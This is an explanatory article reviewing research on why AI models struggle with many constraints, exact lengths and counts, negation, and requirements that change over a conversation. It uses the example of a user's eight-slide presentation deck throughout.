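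Arize sells software for monitoring AI applications, and in its post it recommends using that software to check whether models follow long instructions. But before trying new models, it retested three of the original ones and got similar curves, with differences of up to about ten points at 500 words. It also released its code and data, though nobody else seems to have published a rerun. The improvement on keywords is so large that it is probably real, but a keyword test can't show that models are better at following instructions in general, as Arize partly concedes in its caveats.

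In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules of different kinds at once. The rules included word-count ranges, required and forbidden words, exact opening and closing text, and numbers of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced a single answer that met every rule. Presenting the rules as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table made no difference.

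Much of the contrast arises because Arize and Eliav measure success differently. Arize reports the share of words included, while Eliav's zero is the share of answers with no mistakes. A model that met each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would write a perfect answer 1.7% of the time, which could easily show up as zero in the 20 trials Eliav ran for each setting. An answer that included 99% of 5,000 keywords would fail Eliav's standard because it would miss 50 of them. A zero for every model might also mean that a few of the rules were nearly impossible to meet.

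Kutomanov tried to separate the number of rules from their difficulty by using only one kind of rule, which is to replace one particular word with another in a meaningless text. A program can check every replacement, and no rule affects another. He defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules it can be given while still making a given share of replacements correctly. For GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the capacity at 95% correct was 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. This suggests that adding rules causes errors even when each rule is trivial. But results from a single old model don't show how much the capacity has grown since.

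### Why a structure is harder to keep than a keyword

Once the word "logistics" is in the report, the model has met that constraint, and almost nothing it writes afterwards can undo it. The word can go nearly anywhere, and if the model forgets it in the first section there is still time to use it in the last. "Exactly three paragraphs" is different, because every new paragraph bears on it and the model can break it right at the end. (Why models find counting hard in the first place is a separate matter.)

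Vasileva's results fit this explanation. When the request had no other constraint, the models almost always produced the right number of paragraphs and included the required words. Averaged over requests with different numbers of constraints, they produced the right number of paragraphs 40% of the time and included the required words 80% of the time. For each added constraint, structural constraints as a group lost twice as much of their original pass rate as constraints on particular words and letters.

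Vasileva also scored partial success, so a 48-word text earns 0.96 when the request was for 50 words. The gap between the average partial score and the pass rate shows how often models nearly succeed. For including required words, the gap was only two percentage points. For never using the same word twice, the average partial score was 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%. The models evidently understood that constraint and followed it for most of the text before breaking it. Compliance also fell most for constraints with large gaps as she added others.

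A structural mistake can also break several constraints at once. If the request calls for five sentences whose first letters spell "DREAM", a sixth sentence breaks both the count and the spelling. Failures on constraints of this kind had a correlation of about 0.5, compared with the average of 0.067. Leaving out one keyword does not break the requirement to include the others.

A slide count is a structural constraint, so the rise from 68% to 100% on keyword lists is weak evidence of whether a deck will have eight slides. Image prompts probably fall between the two, since each requested object can often go in several places but all must fit in one picture. Vasileva cites ConceptMix, a 2024 benchmark in which image models that are now old satisfied 83% of prompts with one concept and 8% of those with seven.

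### Constraints on one part of a document

Many constraints apply to only one part of a document, such as a request for a table in section two. Goldstein and colleagues built their benchmark to compare these with constraints that cover the whole document. In the first kind of task, a model receives a topic and an outline, and each constraint belongs to one section. For example, one section must be in German and another must use the word "tournament" at least three times. Tasks with whole-document constraints have no outline. The score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so it is closer to the rate at which models meet each constraint than to the rate at which they meet all of them at once.

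Models did far better when constraints applied to sections than when they applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on section tasks and 0.71 on whole-document tasks, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. The open model Kimi K3 had a smaller gap, with 0.95 and 0.84. The whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints in total, so the number of constraints cannot explain their difficulty. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one model still did significantly worse on whole documents.

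A likely reason is that a rule such as "write in capitals" applies to the entire text, so a single slip breaks it. But some of the gap may come from conflicting constraints. The benchmark includes no check for conflicts within a task, and constraints that all govern the same text have more chances to conflict than constraints in separate sections.

The high scores may also be somewhat inflated. A language model judged the constraints on content, and when people rechecked a sample, the model had accepted 45 of the 78 answers that the people rejected. This probably does not explain the gap, since the model judges in that check were even more lenient when judging whole documents.

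In the sectioned tasks, constraints elsewhere in the document had little effect on strong models' scores. Each step up in the benchmark's four levels of constraint density lowered GPT-5.5's score on a given section by about 1.5%, even though the number of constraints on that section stayed the same. The much weaker GPT-5 nano lost 5.5% per step. A long request may therefore work quite well with a good model if each demand applies to only one slide, but "eight slides" and "no photographs" apply to the whole deck however the user phrases them.

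## Why are counts, lengths and prohibitions especially hard to follow?

A model has to write a required keyword only once, but to produce exactly eight slides it has to keep track, throughout the deck, of how many slides it has written and roughly how much material is left. It also has to give a high probability to ending the deck after the eighth slide and a low probability to ending it anywhere else.

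The model has to work out the count and the estimate for itself as it writes. Unless it drafts the deck first, it can't merge two slides it has already written.

### How a deck runs out of slides

Suppose the user's 20-page report has ten sections of two pages each, and the model starts in the obvious way:

- Slides 1 and 2 are a title and an agenda. Ten sections remain for six slides.
- Slides 3 to 6 cover sections one to four. Six sections remain for two slides.
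- Slide 7 covers section five. Half the report remains for one slide.

If the model carries on in the same way, the deck will have twelve slides instead of eight. If it stops at eight, it must either squeeze five sections onto the last slide or leave most of them out, so the deck will be bad even though it has the right number of slides.

The model made the mistake at slide 3, when some sections already needed to share a slide, though nothing looked wrong yet. By slide 8, the context contained five slides that each covered one section, so another one-section slide was a likely continuation. Even with a perfect running count, the model would have needed a plan to avoid this.

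A request for 200 words raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The mismatch between words and tokens is probably not the main difficulty. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to estimate the length of the models' own summaries. Llama 3.1 8B estimated words better than tokens, and all three made larger errors on longer texts.

### How far off are the lengths?

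Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). They measured the error as

(length written − length requested) / length requested

When the prompt asked for an exact length, the average size of this error was 13% for o3-mini, the best model, compared with 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31% for GPT-4o. These averages include very long targets, where many models stopped far too early.

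Upper limits were much easier to follow than exact lengths. GPT-4o scored 49 out of 100 for hitting exact lengths and 97 for staying under a maximum, which only requires the text to be short enough.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still often miss exact lengths. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models succeeded 49.5% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 was best, at 82.3%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off scored 62.7%. The errors were small, averaging 0.71 words.

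When the prompt allowed anything from 8 to 12 words, compliance rose from 58.3% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 53.7% to 97.0% for GPT-4o mini. Much of this increase came from accepting five lengths instead of one. Still, a user who would be happy with seven to nine slides loses little by asking for that range.

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), eight recent models closely followed limits of 50 to 200 words. With a limit of 1,000 words, their averages ranged from 280 for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them obeyed the limit, but 280 words is far too short for someone who wanted an essay of about 1,000. Grok 4 wrote 181 words with no limit, so the 1,000-word limit did have some effect.

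Some models overshoot longer limits. *MA-Bench* (2026) set a limit of 3,000 words for planning briefs. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never reached the limit in 50 briefs, although it averaged 7,084 without one. Claude Opus 5 reached it in 27 of 30 briefs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, averaging 5,239 words. Claude Sonnet 5 never reached it, so models from the same company can also differ.

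Few studies count sections, the closest thing to slides. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for documents of up to 500 sections. Asked for 100 sections and about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 7 sections and DeepSeek-V3 about 21. Some models stopped early with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others wrote several sections and then skipped to the final one.

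No model completed a request for more than 50 sections, and the models failed about half the time on requests for 50 or fewer. But these are older models, and the task also required a lot of text. An eight-slide deck is far shorter, so planning is more likely to be the problem there.

### What happens inside the model

Models can learn to keep track of length. Old emails and source code often have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for lines of up to 150 characters:

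1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. It estimates the line width from earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to estimate how many characters remain.
4. It compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is likely to write next, and starts a new line if the word won't fit.

The model's internal character count is approximate. Some of its features (patterns of activity that represent something) respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and these ranges widen as the count grows. When Gurnee and colleagues altered the count inside the model, its predictions of line breaks changed, which is good evidence that the model uses the count to predict them.

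So a model can count, estimate what remains and stop in the right place without writing any of this down. But line-breaking is a much easier task than planning a deck. The earlier lines show the model how wide a line should be, whereas "eight" appears only in an instruction. The count also restarts at every line break, and the model has to look only one word ahead, while a deck requires estimating how many slides the rest of a report would fill. The findings therefore don't show that models have a similar mechanism for slides. Models differ even in how well they break lines, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine this.

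A model can also have the right count internally and still give the wrong answer. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven older open models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15. One model, Qwen 2.5 32B, was right every time for lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time for lists of eleven. When the seven models answered wrongly, a simple statistical readout of their internal activity still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases.

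Newer models have largely overcome this problem. According to *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters count lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. A current model should therefore easily recognise that a finished deck has twelve slides, but using that ability in time to write only eight is harder.

He and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. In one small model, attention to the instructions rose at the start of each new section. After about 1,500 tokens it fell to almost nothing, and the model began repeating itself. This fits the idea that the model was no longer using the request, but He and colleagues claim only a correlation.

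### Naming the thing you don't want

A model told to use "no photographs" can break that rule on any slide. The instruction also puts the word "photographs" into the context, and many users suspect this makes photographs more likely.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this suspicion on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Each of 2,500 prompts had an expected one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and an instruction not to use that word. Let P₀ be the probability that the model would have given the word without the instruction. The chance that it gave the word anyway was roughly

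1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

This is about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used, 17% when P₀ is one half, and 45% for a word it was almost certain to use.

The prohibition helped most with the most expected words. Rana's figures imply that it cut their probability by about 56 percentage points on average. For the least expected words, it made almost no difference on average, because small reductions for most prompts cancelled out large increases for a few.

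Naming a forbidden word can make the model more likely to use it, but usually doesn't. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model disobeyed and in 13% of those where it obeyed. Most failures happened because the instruction lowered the probability too little. Rana suggests that leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction might work better, so "illustrate the slides only with charts" may be safer than "no photographs".

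The models in Vasileva's tests usually obeyed word bans, but they might not have used the forbidden words anyway. "No photographs" should be harder to follow in a travel brochure, where a model is more likely to include them, than in a tax report.

Negative wording can also interfere with a count. Zhan and colleagues compared several ways of asking for the same number of words:

| Instruction | Success rate, eleven models |
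|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The double negative in the second row did no harm, so negation can't be the whole explanation. In a separate comparison of nine models, success fell from 54.9% to 36.7% with the positive sentence "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", and to 33.8% with the "avoid" wording. Short, direct wording seems to matter at least as much as positive wording.

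The effect also depends heavily on the model. With the "avoid" wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%.

In one of their tests, which asked for data in a strict format called JSON, the "avoid" wording instead raised the average success rate of six models from 13.1% to 20.6%. The whole increase came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%. The average of the other five fell slightly.

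Image models have more trouble with negation. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared pictures generated from prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with those from matching positive prompts. When a model failed, its picture typically still contained the lamp. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09, which the researchers consider low, on their index of sensitivity to negation. Every open model scored below 0.04.

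This is hard to measure. *NegT2IBench* (2026) notes that the models judging the pictures sometimes report objects that are not there, so some of the unwanted lamps may not be in the pictures. The paper also reports a test in which the part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that encodes the prompt was replaced with one trained to handle negation. Accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, which suggests that misreading the word "without" was not the only problem, at least in that old model.

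### Counting objects in pictures

Numbers are difficult for image models too. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) tested 15 models on requests for 1 to 15 objects. On average, they drew the right number 42% of the time. Rewriting the prompts lowered accuracy to 26% when the new prompt broke the number into a product, 23% when it broke it into a sum, and 20% when it said where the objects should go. Asking for a grid lowered accuracy the least.

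Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, offer an explanation for why large numbers are harder. In their account, the objects compete for a limited number of places in the picture where a viewer could tell them apart. If n objects land at random among R such places, the number lost to collisions is at first about

n(n − 1) / 2R

With 200 places, a set of 5 objects would lose 0.05 objects on average, a set of 20 would lose about one, and a set of 50 would lose about six. Coordinating the positions reduces these losses, which may be why the grid prompts did less badly than the others.

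Wadhwa and colleagues tested five commercial systems, two open models and two specialised counting methods on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Accuracy fell sharply as the requested number rose, and all of them performed poorly above 50. The claim that these systems cannot count is therefore still fair for large numbers but too strong for small ones.

Some current models struggle with counts well below 50. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), Qwen-Image was asked for up to 30 objects and drew exactly the right number in about 14% of 144 pictures. The test used a compressed version of the model. Its automatic counter matched human counts on only 55% of the pictures and tended to miss objects, so the true rate may well be higher. Automatic judges can also score pictures too high. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), one judge scored a set of 2,280 pictures at 83% to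 85%, depending on its instructions, while human counts gave 79%.

The claim about prompt refinement is harder to update, because the 2025 tests covered only a few rewriting templates on older models, and none of these newer results shows whether better wording helps current models count.

### Reasoning first, or using a counter

A model that reasons before it answers can assign the ten sections to six slides before writing any of them. It can also draft a text, count the words and revise. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this, but it only partly worked for short texts and failed for long ones. With reasoning on, Claude's score for exact lengths rose from 55 to 61, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 48 to 44. Xu and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning in a newer model, Qwen3.5 27B, on format constraints in general.

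In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols without tools. Models typically counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on did not change the median limit, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens.

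Dai and Fan argue that notes help little when the items are identical. A model can write "40 so far", but nothing in the row of symbols marks which one was the fortieth. Reasoning helped much more when the model had to track objects as they swapped places, where it can write down each new position. On that task, reasoning improved 12 of 13 models, with a median improvement of 4.6-fold.

Slides are much more like the second task, because their contents differ and the model can number them. Asking for a numbered outline before the deck should therefore help, though nobody seems to have tested this on slide counts. A similar method works for word counts. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) had models write a visible countdown along with the text, so they never had to keep count internally.

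Software can also do the counting. Xiao and colleagues interrupted small models at the end of each sentence and inserted the current length into the text. In summaries of government reports, with targets of 5 to 30 sentences, Qwen3-8B hit the target exactly 79% of the time, up from 36%. For biographies, the rate rose from 26% to 98%. Summary quality dropped slightly, and on general questions the models sometimes wrote up to the target length even when this made the answer worse.

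That counter runs while the model is writing. A chat product with a code tool more often counts a finished draft, and there seems to be no published test of how much this helps the leading models meet requested lengths or slide counts. A short program can reliably count the slides in a deck, but the model would then have to decide what to merge or cut. Even if the software accepted only decks with eight slides, the model would still have to fit ten sections into them.

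## What happens when requirements are added or changed over several messages?

Suppose the user finally gets her eight-slide deck. It looks cramped, so she types, "Make it ten, and add a chart of the costs." She likes the chart, but her manager allows only eight slides, so she types, "Back to eight, but keep the new chart."

"Ten" is now a superseded instruction. She has withdrawn it, but it is still in the context, along with the ten-slide deck the model made because of it. Before the model can answer her last message, it has to work out which requirements still apply:

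| Her message | Requirements that apply | Superseded |
|---|---|---|
| Eight slides, highlighted passages, no photographs | Eight slides, highlighted passages, no photographs | None |
| Make it ten, and add a chart of the costs | Ten slides, highlighted passages, no photographs, cost chart | Eight slides |
| Back to eight, but keep the new chart | Eight slides, highlighted passages, no photographs, that same chart | Ten slides |

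Her last message is also ambiguous. She might want the first deck with the chart fitted in, or the ten-slide deck cut to eight. The chart she wants to keep exists only in one of the model's replies.

Researchers have mostly studied such conversations with tasks that are easier to mark than slide decks, such as maths problems and database queries.

### The same request in one message or in pieces

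*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a user states requirements one at a time. The study split each of about 600 requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In an example from the paper's 2025 preprint, the original problem asks how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for his snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate in later messages.

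A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The model under test was not told that more was coming. A program scored each answer it gave, and the best score in the conversation counted. This favoured the split version, since the model could make several attempts.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. All 15 models did worse on every task when the request came in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The relative loss averaged 39% across all models and tasks.

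Splitting a request also changes its wording, so Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the request over a conversation.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran every request ten times per model, which let them compare good runs with bad ones. If S is the set of scores for one request, then

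aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Suppose two models each average 60 out of 100 over ten requests. The first always succeeds on six of the requests and always fails on the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second succeeds in six out of ten runs on every request, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

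Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by about 15% and raised unreliability by 112%. On average, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad run on the same split request.

Lowering the temperature did not make GPT-4o reliable when a request came in pieces. A temperature of zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the whole request at once. When the request came in pieces, unreliability stayed at around 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

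Reliability also fell with as few as two messages. In a smaller test with 31 complex requests, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight.

These measures describe the loss but do not explain it. If a model's chance of success on every request falls from 95% to 65%, ten runs of a request will almost always still include some good ones, so aptitude barely changes. But most requests will now also have several bad runs, so unreliability rises sharply. Almost any cause that makes a good model fail more often should therefore produce a large rise in unreliability.

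### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues' explanation is that models answer before they have all the requirements. A model fills the gaps with guesses, then builds on its own answer when the real requirements arrive. On the maths and Python tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first answered in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth.

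This is only a correlation, and some problems may both invite an early answer and be harder to get right. But the final answers also show signs of keeping material from earlier attempts. In four of the tasks, they tended to be 20% to 300% longer when the request was split over several messages than when it was given in one. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer.

Two remedies involved repeating the requirements. In one, every message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the user waited until the end, said that the earlier answers were wrong, listed every requirement and asked for another try. These are the average scores on four tasks:

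| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, repeating earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a full list | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Giving the full list of requirements at the end recovered about half of the loss. Laban and colleagues call this unrealistic because software can't know which message will be the last, though a user who is unhappy with a result can write such a list at any time. The researchers also added a line to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask questions, which gained about one point.

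### Revising a requirement or switching tasks

The simulated user in those tests only added information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) also made the user change her mind. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant in New York. She might then reveal that she is vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

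They built each conversation backwards from a benchmark problem, so that by the last message the user always wanted the answer to the original problem. This meant they could mark the final answer in the usual way. Conversations in the main test had up to seven user messages, with two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the nine models, first with the problem in one message and then with the changing conversation:

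| Model | Simple maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Oddly, GPT-5.5's performance fell most on the easiest task, possibly because a model repairing software can recheck the code and run tests, while a single outdated number is enough to make a maths answer wrong. The software figures are also rough, since there were only 50 tasks and GPT-5.5's drop amounts to three of them.

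GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repairs in the changing conversations. Tack and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls per message, and they report that several models reached this limit or ran out of time. Most of the calls searched or read files, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran or edited code. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about whether these models understood what the user wanted. DeepSeek V3.2's perfect stability is just as hard to interpret, because it was one of two models allowed 200 calls per message.

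Revising a value did little harm by itself. GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% on maths with two revisions alone, 96.0% with two reveals, and 87.5% with two switches. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches. In web research, however, two reveals alone lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%.

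Two reveals are a mild test, so these small losses don't show that newer models have overcome the problem Laban and colleagues found. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test with newer models, which lost only somewhat less than GPT-4o when requests came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o.

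New requirements can also break work that was already right. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) follows six models through eight-turn conversations and reports that, depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. Later turns rarely restored it.

### Requirements that no longer apply

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built IntentFlux, a benchmark in which a simulated user gives a value and later replaces it, or adds a constraint and later withdraws it. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if following it would change the score. The user's last message asks for the answer without repeating the requirements.

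The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 125 tasks. When the models received the final requirements in one message, they got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right. In the conversations with the most superseded material, they got 18% to 26%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest in those conversations, at 18.4%, down from 59.2% with a single message.

Conversations with more changes are also longer, so length might have caused the loss. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, the same tasks in three ways. The scores include partial credit:

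- With all the requirements in a single message, it scored 0.778.
- With all the requirements in the first message, followed by neutral messages saying that nothing had changed, it scored 0.734.
- With requirements that changed over the same number of turns, it scored 0.469.

The extra turns lowered the score by only 0.044, so length alone explains little of the loss. The 0.265 difference between the last two scores reflects more than revision, because the neutral conversation gave the model the whole request at the start, while the changing one spread it over many messages. Laban and colleagues showed that spreading out a request lowers performance even when no requirement changes. A fourth version, with requirements spread over several messages but never revised, would separate the effect of spreading them out from the effect of revising them.

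Maths did not follow the pattern. Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 with neutral messages, and was also 0.667 with revisions. The extra turns therefore accounted for the whole drop, though there were only 21 maths problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model committing to an answer too early.

A reading of some of the conversations showed that models often did leave out a requirement the user had deleted. In the tool-calling tasks, a common mistake was putting a new value in the wrong place, much like responding to "back to eight" by cutting the chart to eight bars.

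### A separate list of active requirements

If the model has trouble working out which requirements still apply, another program could keep track of them. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, in which a language model updates a list of active requirements after each message. When the user replaces or withdraws a requirement, this tracker deletes it, along with any conclusions based on it. For example, if the model had decided to spread the costs over two slides because there was room for ten, that decision should be deleted when the ten-slide limit changes. The software then inserts the list just before the user's latest message. StateForge also checks the format of the answer and can have the model rewrite it.

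In a separate run on the 125 tasks, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 without help, 0.467 with StateForge, and 0.549 when the researchers supplied a perfectly accurate list. The single-message score was 0.778, so StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss and the perfect list less than half.

Two systems that condensed the history instead scored 0.354 and 0.392, little different from the score with no help. A summary can keep both "ten slides" and "eight slides", so the model still has to determine which one applies.

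StateForge may not need its elaborate tracking, though. In another comparison, a plain recap with the same number of model calls scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. The benefit may come from restating the requirements near the end. In a test with live tools, the model's score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when requirements changed, but was 0.720 when they changed and the user restated them at the end.

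### Do models misunderstand the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, trace the problem to a mismatch in intent rather than to unreliability. In their account, when a user leaves something out, the model guesses what an average user would want. This is sensible, since developers train models to be helpful and people dislike endless questions. But if the user's next message adds a detail without correcting the guess, the model may treat the guess as approved.

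They conclude that larger models won't fix this, because the user's words don't contain enough information. They point out that models of all sizes suffered about the same relative loss in the tests by Laban and colleagues. (They put that loss at about 60%, which is actually the share of performance the models kept.)

Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the main model sees it. The mediator follows rules that another model drew from a few earlier failures. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5% over four tasks when requests came in pieces, compared with about 91% when they came complete. The mediator raised the score for requests in pieces to 72.6%. It also raised GPT-4o mini from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised it only to 56.5%.

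So the models had probably not just forgotten what the user said. But the mediator's success does not show that misunderstanding was the cause, because the mediator both clarifies the request and keeps the main model from reading its own earlier attempts.

The argument about missing information also fits these tests poorly. By the last message, the user has stated every requirement, and the mediator can write a better request without learning anything new about the task. The argument is more convincing early in a conversation, or for real users who never mention something they care about.

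In a better test, Laban and colleagues gave the model the full list of requirements at the end of the conversation, which left nothing to infer. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with that list, compared with 90.9 when the list came in a fresh conversation. A large gap also remained in IntentFlux, even with a perfect list. Misunderstanding may well account for part of the loss, but something about the earlier conversation lowers scores even when the request is clear.

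### Do the model's own replies get in the way?

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model switched methods but kept a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the context, the model wrote correct code.

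Li and colleagues tested this on 2,973 finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the requests had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so this recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

The average effect is small, but it combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking the replies turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Tool calling improved by 0.223, while programming got worse by 0.133. Replacing the replies with filler of about the same length had the same effect as replacing them with the single word, so the benefit did not come from a shorter context.

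Some earlier replies contain mistakes, and others contain work the model still needs. Blanking every reply in the slide conversation would remove the outdated ten-slide deck, but also the chart the user wants to keep. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those with the full history, or better, though such a summary wouldn't preserve a chart either.

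### Does a long conversation do harm by itself?

The neutral messages in IntentFlux lowered performance only slightly outside maths, and Xu and colleagues found that length had no effect in conversations with four to ten user messages. But in *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that performance declined over 50 turns. Simulated users asked a series of everyday questions, and the model had to follow rules such as "Don't use any pronouns" in every answer.

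The average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when they had one rule that never changed, and by 38% when they had three rules from the start. It fell by 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time, although that figure compares accuracy with one rule to accuracy with three. Still, after the user added the third rule, the models did worse than in conversations that had all three from the start.

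When the user replaced a rule, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell faster than before. So a newly stated rule works well even late in a conversation. But the new rule was chosen at random, and a model could often follow it while still following the old one, so this result doesn't show that superseded rules are harmless.

Some of the decline may have occurred because some conversations outgrew the model's context and the software dropped the oldest messages, possibly including the rule itself. But accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed version of the test, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns. Most of the models were small or medium-sized open ones. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in the mixed test and the tests with one rule at a time.

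Length therefore seems to matter for a standing rule, such as a request for British spelling made forty messages ago. It is unlikely to explain failures after three messages. The scattered requirements and the model's earlier attempts are more likely causes of those failures, though the controls used so far don't show how much each contributes. The relative importance of these causes probably also depends on the system. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports on models that look up documents before answering. Some did worse as soon as the question was posed as conversational clues, while others found the right documents but failed to use them. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

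### Back to eight slides

A current model will probably register the change to eight slides, since GPT-5.1 kept track of revised values well. Leftovers from the ten-slide version are more likely to cause trouble. The agenda may still list a section that no longer exists, or slide 3 may refer the audience to a table on slide 9. The model must also remove or merge something to make room for the chart, and the user hasn't said what.

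Laban and colleagues advise users in this position to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message, which the model can write from the old conversation. She would need to attach the chart to the new conversation. The model would also rewrite all eight slides, so she would lose everything she liked about the old deck. If she wants to keep most of it, she could stay in the old conversation and say exactly which slides to merge.

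## Does repeating or emphasising an instruction help?

A user who asked for eight slides and got twelve will often repeat the instruction more forcefully: "EIGHT slides. This is important." She could instead have stated it twice in her first prompt, or she could start a new conversation and write everything out in one message. A second copy of the instruction or a word in capitals adds a few tokens to the context, while a complaint adds a whole turn after a failed attempt. A new conversation removes the failed attempts from the context.

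### Stating it twice in one prompt

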